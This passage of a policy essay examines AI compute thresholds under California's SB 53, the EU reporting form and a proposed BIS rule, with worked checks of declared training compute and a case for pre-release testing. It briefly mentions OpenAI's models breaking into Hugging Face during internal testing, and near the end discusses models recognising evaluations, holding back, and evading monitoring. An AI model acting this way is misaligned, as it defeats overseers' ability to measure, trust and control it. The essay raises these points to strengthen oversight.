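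Lawmakers could also base the trigger on the developer. California already does this in part, through its $500 million revenue test. It could go further and apply the Act to every new general-purpose model from a large developer that has trained at least one model above 10^26 operations. That would cover all of Anthropic's new Claude models without counting their operations. This rule would miss a new company that reached the frontier efficiently, without ever training a model above the threshold. A trigger based on total spending on AI research might catch that company and would also include the experiments that training totals leave out.

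The table applies the main proposals to a large developer's model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations and to the July incident, assuming that OpenAI's models were trained with more than 10^26 operations.

| Proposal | Is the smaller model covered? | Would OpenAI have had to report the incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Present law | No | No, on the state's reading |
| Anthropic: 10^25 operations for large developers | Yes | No, unless the definition of an incident also changes |
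| OpenAI: monitoring during training and evaluation | No | Probably, if the amendment makes such incidents reportable |
| November state report: baseline standards and wider reporting | Probably | Probably |
| Trigger based on dangerous capabilities | Yes, if tests find them | Only with a wider definition of an incident |
| Trigger based on the developer | Yes | Only with a wider definition of an incident |

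Combining Anthropic's proposal with OpenAI's would cover both cases, and neither company would have to give up its own.

### The case for keeping a compute threshold

The main advantage of compute is still that a developer can calculate it before training, and so can quickly check whether a planned run will exceed 10^26 operations. The developer can't know in advance whether the model will pass a test of hacking ability, and may not find out until the model has been used internally for months.

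A compute threshold also spares small developers. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed needs about 70 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, renting the chips alone would cost about $140 million, which few start-ups or universities can afford. At a threshold of 10^25, the cost would be about $14 million, which many more organisations could afford. This is presumably why Anthropic would apply the lower threshold only to large developers.

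The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has proposed lower thresholds. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and oversight for those above 10^22. At the same prices, 10^22 FLOP costs about $14,000. A rule at that level would miss far fewer dangerous models, but officials would also have to supervise a great many student projects and small companies.

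*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a MIRI fellowship project, examined whether developers could get around such thresholds by letting a small model work longer on each answer. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by training compute and compared the average scores of the ten best in each group at different token budgets. Models with more training compute scored higher at every budget, and extra tokens eventually stopped helping. Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on the science benchmark GPQA, while those trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300.

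The study puts this at 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, or about 25 times as much. Its token counts give a ratio of about 14, so the substitution seems to need somewhat less extra inference than the study reports. The trade-off also varied between tasks. OpenAI released two open models on the same day in 2025, and the larger took about nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. On tau2-bench, which tests AI agents in customer-service tasks, the smaller one gained more.

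This is reasonable evidence that training compute still limits what a model can do, at least among models of a similar age. It doesn't address the problem raised by Anthropic's statement, which concerns better training methods rather than longer answers. The study's charts show newer models scoring higher than older ones with the same number of tokens. The study also finds that the cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of performance fell by a median factor of 73 a year. That makes it cheaper to have a strong model generate training data for the next one, which Ruiloba Portilla considers the more worrying way around a threshold.

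The LessWrong discussion raised the same problem for international agreements. backslashN pointed to Plan A, a proposal that would let developers publish their algorithmic advances because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than the plan assumed, smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are about three times as efficient, training an equivalent model would still take about 10^26. On Nesov's guesses, a compute threshold would still be of some use against the most capable models, but with very little margin.

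### Federal access before release

The federal government has meanwhile stopped relying on what companies report about their training. BIS's survey and proposed rule had asked companies to report their plans and test results, but a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October.

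The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but that June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. The Lawfare article argues that this amounts to a licensing system in practice.

Government testers with access to a model can measure a dangerous ability directly instead of inferring it from the declared compute total. An efficient model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations therefore gets no advantage over a wasteful one trained with five times as much. Testers can also give every company's model the same tasks and token limit, which makes the results easier to compare than companies' summaries of their own tests.

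It is hard to judge how well the testing works. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that the White House had announced its framework for evaluating frontier capabilities but would not publish it, so outsiders can't tell which models it covers or what happens after a worrying result. Anthropic has offered more open, though voluntary, access. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it describes a plan to give outside evaluators from several organisations about the same access to its systems and data as its own risk assessors have. They could check the company's statement about 10^26 operations, if their terms allow it.

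Access 30 days before release also comes too late for a tester to influence how the company trained the model. BIS, by contrast, would have asked about training runs planned for the next six months. The access also comes too late to catch problems during internal use, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing them internally.

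## What can be calculated from each set of fields

Before a model exists, a regulator can estimate its abilities only from what the developer reports about training. The table compares the reports under BIS's proposed rule, the EU rules and California's SB 53. "Required" means the company must supply the item, "optional" means it could mention the item in a free-text answer, and "absent" means no listed topic or field covers the item.

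| Information | BIS proposed rule, 2024 | EU rules and Code, 2025 | California's SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | Absent | Required | Absent |
| Compute split by training stage | Absent | Optional | Absent |
| Total parameters | Absent | Required | Absent |
| Active parameters | Absent | Optional | Absent |
| Size of the data set, for example in tokens | Absent | Required | Absent |
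| Repeated passes over the data | Absent | Optional | Absent |
| Data mixture | Absent | Types and sources required, exact shares optional | Absent |
| Hardware days | Absent | Required | Absent |
| Counting method | Absent | Required | Absent |
| Pretraining loss | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Test results | Required if the company has run red-team tests | Required for models with systemic risk, in separate documents | Summary required from large frontier developers |
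| When due | Notice every quarter for the next six months, answers 30 days after BIS's questions | Compute total within two weeks of meeting 10^25 FLOP or knowing that the model will, Model Report before release, form on request | By deployment, with summaries on internal use usually every three months |

The BIS column follows the topics listed in the Federal Register (2024). "Absent" means that a figure is not on that list, though BIS could have asked for it. The EU column describes a company that signed the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). California's developers may volunteer more information, and the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) encourages them to match or exceed the industry's best practices.

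Only the EU rules supply enough numbers to calculate with.

### A worked EU form

Suppose a provider sends the AI Office a form with these invented entries:

- total parameters: 4.0 × 10^11
- training data: 1.5 × 10^13 tokens
- training compute: 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP
- hardware days: 7 × 10^5 Nvidia H100 days

An official can first check whether the chips could have done the work. At the peak speed that the Commission uses for the H100, they could have performed at most

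7 × 10^5 days × 86,400 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 5.98 × 10^25 FLOP.

The declared total is 40% of that. Because the provider rounded its entries, the true ratio could be from about 37% to 44%, all of which is plausible utilisation for a large training run.

The energy entry provides another check. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone could have used about 12,000 megawatt-hours. The rest of the servers and the cooling would add to that, so an entry of 15,000 or 20,000 megawatt-hours would be unsurprising, but an entry of 3,000 would need an explanation.

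The official can also try the 6ND shortcut with the total number of parameters:

6 × 4.0 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is 50% more compute than the provider declared, so the developer can't have used every parameter for every token. The model probably uses a mixture of experts. If the developer trained on the whole data set at least once, at most about 2.7 × 10^11 of the parameters were active for each token.

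That is only an upper limit, and very different models satisfy it. Model P (for pretraining) has 2.7 × 10^11 active parameters, and its developer spent nearly all the compute on pretraining. Model R (for reinforcement learning) has 3 × 10^10 active parameters, and its developer spent 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP on pretraining and the other 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP on later training.

| | Model P | Model R |
|---|---|---|
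| Total parameters | 4.0 × 10^11 | 4.0 × 10^11 |
| Data set | 1.5 × 10^13 tokens | 1.5 × 10^13 tokens |
| Total compute | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Active parameters | 2.7 × 10^11 | 3.0 × 10^10 |
| Pretraining compute | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Later training | Almost none | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Loss with Hoffmann and colleagues' values | 1.83 | 1.89 |
| Loss with the refitted values | 1.90 | 1.95 |

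The first three rows are identical. If both developers' chips averaged 40% utilisation, the hardware days would match too. Other models would also fit, such as one with 6.7 × 10^10 active parameters that used the same total compute on four passes over the data.

To get the losses, I put the active parameters and the data set into the Hoffmann formula. For Model P, with the published values,

L = 1.69 + 0.053 + 0.084 ≈ 1.83,

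where 0.053 is the penalty for limited size and 0.084 the penalty for limited data. Model R's size penalty is 0.111, which raises its loss to 1.89.

These figures are only illustrative. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to models trained on at most 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of the data here. They also worked mainly with dense models. A mixture-of-experts model usually predicts text better than a dense model with the same number of active parameters, so the formula probably underestimates Model R's performance.

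More seriously, the formula has no term for later training, which took almost 90% of Model R's compute. Measuring the loss instead of calculating it might not help, even at the end of training, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, not for predicting the next word of an unseen text. Model R could be far better than Model P at programming and mathematics despite its higher loss.

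OpenAI's models show the same reversal. GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3 but scored lower on Anthropic's internal capability scale (137 against 149), according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

### What the rest of the form adds

The four entries can't distinguish Model P from Model R, but another field on the *Model Documentation Form* probably can. Providers have to report how much compute the finished model uses on a task they describe, such as generating 100,000 tokens. At two operations per active parameter per token, Model P would need about 5.3 × 10^16 FLOP for that task and Model R about 6.0 × 10^15.

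An official could use Model R's entry to calculate its number of active parameters (3 × 10^10), and then the compute needed for one pass over the data (2.7 × 10^24 FLOP). The other 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP might have gone to about eight further passes, generating synthetic data or a lot of reinforcement learning. The provider's 400 words on the training process should show which of these happened, but not necessarily how much compute each one took.

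This calculation works only if the provider counted operations. A provider that multiplied the chips' running time by their peak speed would greatly overstate the compute, because chips generating text often leave much of their arithmetic capacity idle. The form's sample entry is 5.1 × 10^17 FLOP. If that were the compute for the sample task of 100,000 tokens, the model would have about 2.6 trillion active parameters. The two samples are probably unrelated, but if a real entry were that high, an official should ask how the provider measured it.

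The data field could also identify Model R, depending on how the provider interprets the field. If the model generated all the tokens used in its later training and then trained on them, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would cover about 89 trillion tokens. A provider that counted those tokens as training data would enter 1.0 × 10^14 instead of 1.5 × 10^13. The form doesn't specify which entry is right.

National authorities could calculate less. For either model, they would see a range of 100 to 500 billion parameters, 2 × 10^13 tokens if the provider rounded to one significant figure, and 10^25 FLOP. They would also get the inference figure to two significant figures, so they could estimate the active parameters more precisely than the total. But their compute total is too coarse to show how much compute was left over for later training.

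### Which errors matter

Ho and colleagues' estimate of sixfold yearly efficiency gains makes it possible to express an error in compute as an amount of time. An error by a factor of f is worth

12 × log f / log 6 months.

A tenfold difference in compute therefore equals about 15 months of progress. The last column of the table shows the effect on a forecast of an agent's time horizon, calculated with the slope of 0.454 that Whitfill and colleagues found in two model families.

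| What the official doesn't know | Possible error in compute | Equivalent time | Error in the predicted time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The digits lost in rounding to two significant figures | At most 5% | 10 days | 2% |
| The true total, within the Commission's tolerance | 30% | About 2 months | About 15% |
| Whether efficiency grew 3.5-fold or sixfold a year, over two years | 2.9 times | 7 months | 1.6 times |
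| Whether the methods are a year older or newer | 6 times | 12 months | 2.3 times |
| Whether pretraining used Model P's compute or Model R's | 8.9 times | 15 months | 2.7 times |
| Anything beyond the order of magnitude | Up to 10 times | 15 months | 2.8 times |

The row for Models P and R assigns no value to later training, although such training does have value. The row shows how much pretraining compute can differ between two models with the same total training compute. Nobody has a reliable rate for converting reinforcement learning compute into equivalent pretraining compute.

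The AI Office would learn a lot from a breakdown of total training compute by training stage, even if providers rounded each part to one significant figure, but almost nothing from a third significant figure in the total.

The release date reduces the uncertainty about methods. A model released in late 2026 almost certainly benefited from better methods than one released in 2024 with the same compute. But the provider reports on the form when it released the model, not when it finished pretraining, and a company can keep improving an old pretrained model for a year or more.

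The pace of progress also changes. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capability index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted only slightly more than half of the later gains. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up in 2024, but by 40% and in October, so the size and date of the change depend on the measure.

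A release date also doesn't show how efficiently a particular company trains its models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he can't see their data. If he is right, a formula that fits the average company would underestimate Claude models with the same release date and compute.

Some of these differences come from data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public data sets from the same years. They trained models on the combinations, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

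If the two gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year, which is much slower than Ho and colleagues' sixfold. The experiment left out companies' private methods, post-training and any technique that helps only in larger runs, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. But they show that an official can't safely apply one efficiency figure to every kind of model.

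### Triggering a legal duty

The EU rules work best as a trigger because they combine a reported number with detailed counting rules. An error within the accepted 30% could change whether a model crosses the threshold only if its reported total is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP. The invented provider's 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP is above that range, so the model would still be over the threshold even if the figure were wrong by the full 30%.

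That is precise enough for the first filter that *Training Compute Thresholds* proposes, though efficient or distilled models can still stay below it.

BIS's proposed rule would also have worked as a trigger, often an earlier one, once BIS had clarified whether to add training stages together. But if a company sent no notice, BIS would have had no reported total to use in questioning it.

California's SB 53 threshold of 10^26 training operations relies on each developer's own, unreported count. Model P and Model R are both far below that threshold, so SB 53 wouldn't apply to them.

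### Checking a declaration

Of the three forms, only the EU one lets an official compare a company's figures with one another. At a utilisation of 30% to 50%, the hypothetical provider's hardware days imply a total of 1.8 to 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP. This range is about as accurate as the estimate the Commission accepts from the provider.

If the provider had declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP with the same hardware days, utilisation would have been only 15%, and the official should ask why. There could be an honest explanation, for instance that the chips spent much of their time generating text for reinforcement learning, or that the provider included days spent on failed experiments. If the provider had declared 7 × 10^25 FLOP, the chips would have had to exceed their 16-bit peak speed. The provider might have used faster 8-bit arithmetic or made a mistake.

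These checks catch careless errors better than deliberate misreporting. A company that understated its compute could understate its hardware days and energy by the same proportion, and every ratio would look normal. To catch that, an inspector needs records from outside the form, such as electricity bills or the data centre's logs.

BIS had the legal power to get such records. It noted in its proposal that the Defense Production Act allows the government to inspect companies' records and premises and take sworn testimony. But it had no declared figures to compare the records with, apart from the total computing power of each large cluster.

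There is almost nothing to check in California. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and bars large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their safety frameworks. A developer that volunteered a false compute figure might not break either rule.

### Predicting what a model can do

None of the three regimes currently supports capability prediction. The AI Office comes closest, because with a complete form it can often estimate the active parameters and pretraining compute and compare the result with the developer's earlier models. If the developer has not changed its methods, this comparison could give a useful forecast of general ability. The Office would still lack a measure of efficiency, a relation fitted to dangerous abilities and a tested error range.

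It could build some of this itself from the forms and Model Reports, but the legal limit on requests and the differences between companies' tests would make that difficult.

BIS proposed a weak list of fields, but the proposal might have become a good research programme if BIS had used its power to ask every company for the same training inputs.

An official cannot use the information disclosed under SB 53 to predict a model's abilities before testing, but the law's risk assessment summaries can still reveal more about an existing model's dangers than a perfectly completed EU form.

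### The fields that would help most

Four additions would make the biggest difference:

1. Compute for each training stage, with text generation listed separately from updates to the parameters.
2. Active parameters and the number of tokens processed in pretraining, including repeats.
3. Pretraining loss on a shared set of texts, measured per character.
4. Results on a few common tests, with the number of tokens the model could use.

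The first two would immediately distinguish Model P from Model R. Developers should already have these figures or be able to calculate them from their training records, so reporting them would take little extra work.

Loss would help an official estimate how efficiently a company pretrains its models. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared data set for measuring it. The data set would have to stay secret, or developers could train on it. It should also include several kinds of text, since a model trained mostly on code will do better on code. Patel and Han avoided comparing their models by loss for a similar reason: each training data set would have favoured some test texts over others.

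Mowshowitz would accept loss figures that can't yet be compared across companies, because the trend within one family of models is already informative, and that seems a sensible way to start. Kaplan warns that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. It has less reason to do so if the figure is used only for forecasting. If a low loss triggered legal duties, auditors would need to inspect the training program and data. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors might also train the model further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden.

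A detailed data mixture would be useful too, but I would rank it lower.

Percentages of web text, code and synthetic data don't show how well a developer filtered the data, and filtering is part of what improved between 2019 and 2025. Loss and results on common tests would reflect some of the data's quality without revealing how the developer prepared it.

These figures are commercially sensitive, so companies would object to disclosing them. But OpenAI has published its losses, and Pachocki argues that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs the advantage that publishing them gives competitors. McCandlish made a similar judgement about disclosing Anthropic's training compute. If companies can tell the public this much, they can reasonably tell a regulator somewhat more in confidence.

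### Why not just test the model?

Testing a finished model is usually better than predicting its abilities. Predictions also depend on tests, because someone has to measure earlier models before fitting a relation between training and ability. A regulator with a limited budget should therefore pay for good tests first.

Before training, there is no model to test, but a forecast could help an official decide how soon to arrange testers or whether to ask about protection against theft. For those decisions, it would be enough to know whether the model will probably resemble its predecessor or go well beyond it.

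There may also be no test for the ability that matters. In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki writes of the capabilities he expects next that "we may not be testing for them today". Prediction helps only a little, since nobody can fit a formula to a test that doesn't exist yet. Testers could still treat an unusually low loss or a large increase in reinforcement learning as a reason to look beyond their standard tests.

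Even when a test exists, its result may be wrong. Pachocki also expects models to become better at detecting when they are being evaluated or trained, and a model that detects a test may behave differently during it. Kaplan wants developers to track how well their models can evade monitoring, alongside loss and overall capability. A low token limit or a badly configured agent program can also make a model seem less capable than it is.

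In these cases, a forecast can be used to check the test. Suppose the developer's previous model and Whitfill and colleagues' slope predict a time horizon of about 3.3 hours for a new model. If testers measure only one hour, the training run may have gone badly, the testers may have set the token limit too low, or the model may have held back. The forecast can't show which explanation is right, but it gives the testers a reason to rerun the test with more tokens and to try further training.

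The check would fail if the earlier model had also held back, because the forecast would then be too low as well. It would work best if testers had good reason to trust some of the earlier results, such as those from models too weak to recognise a test.
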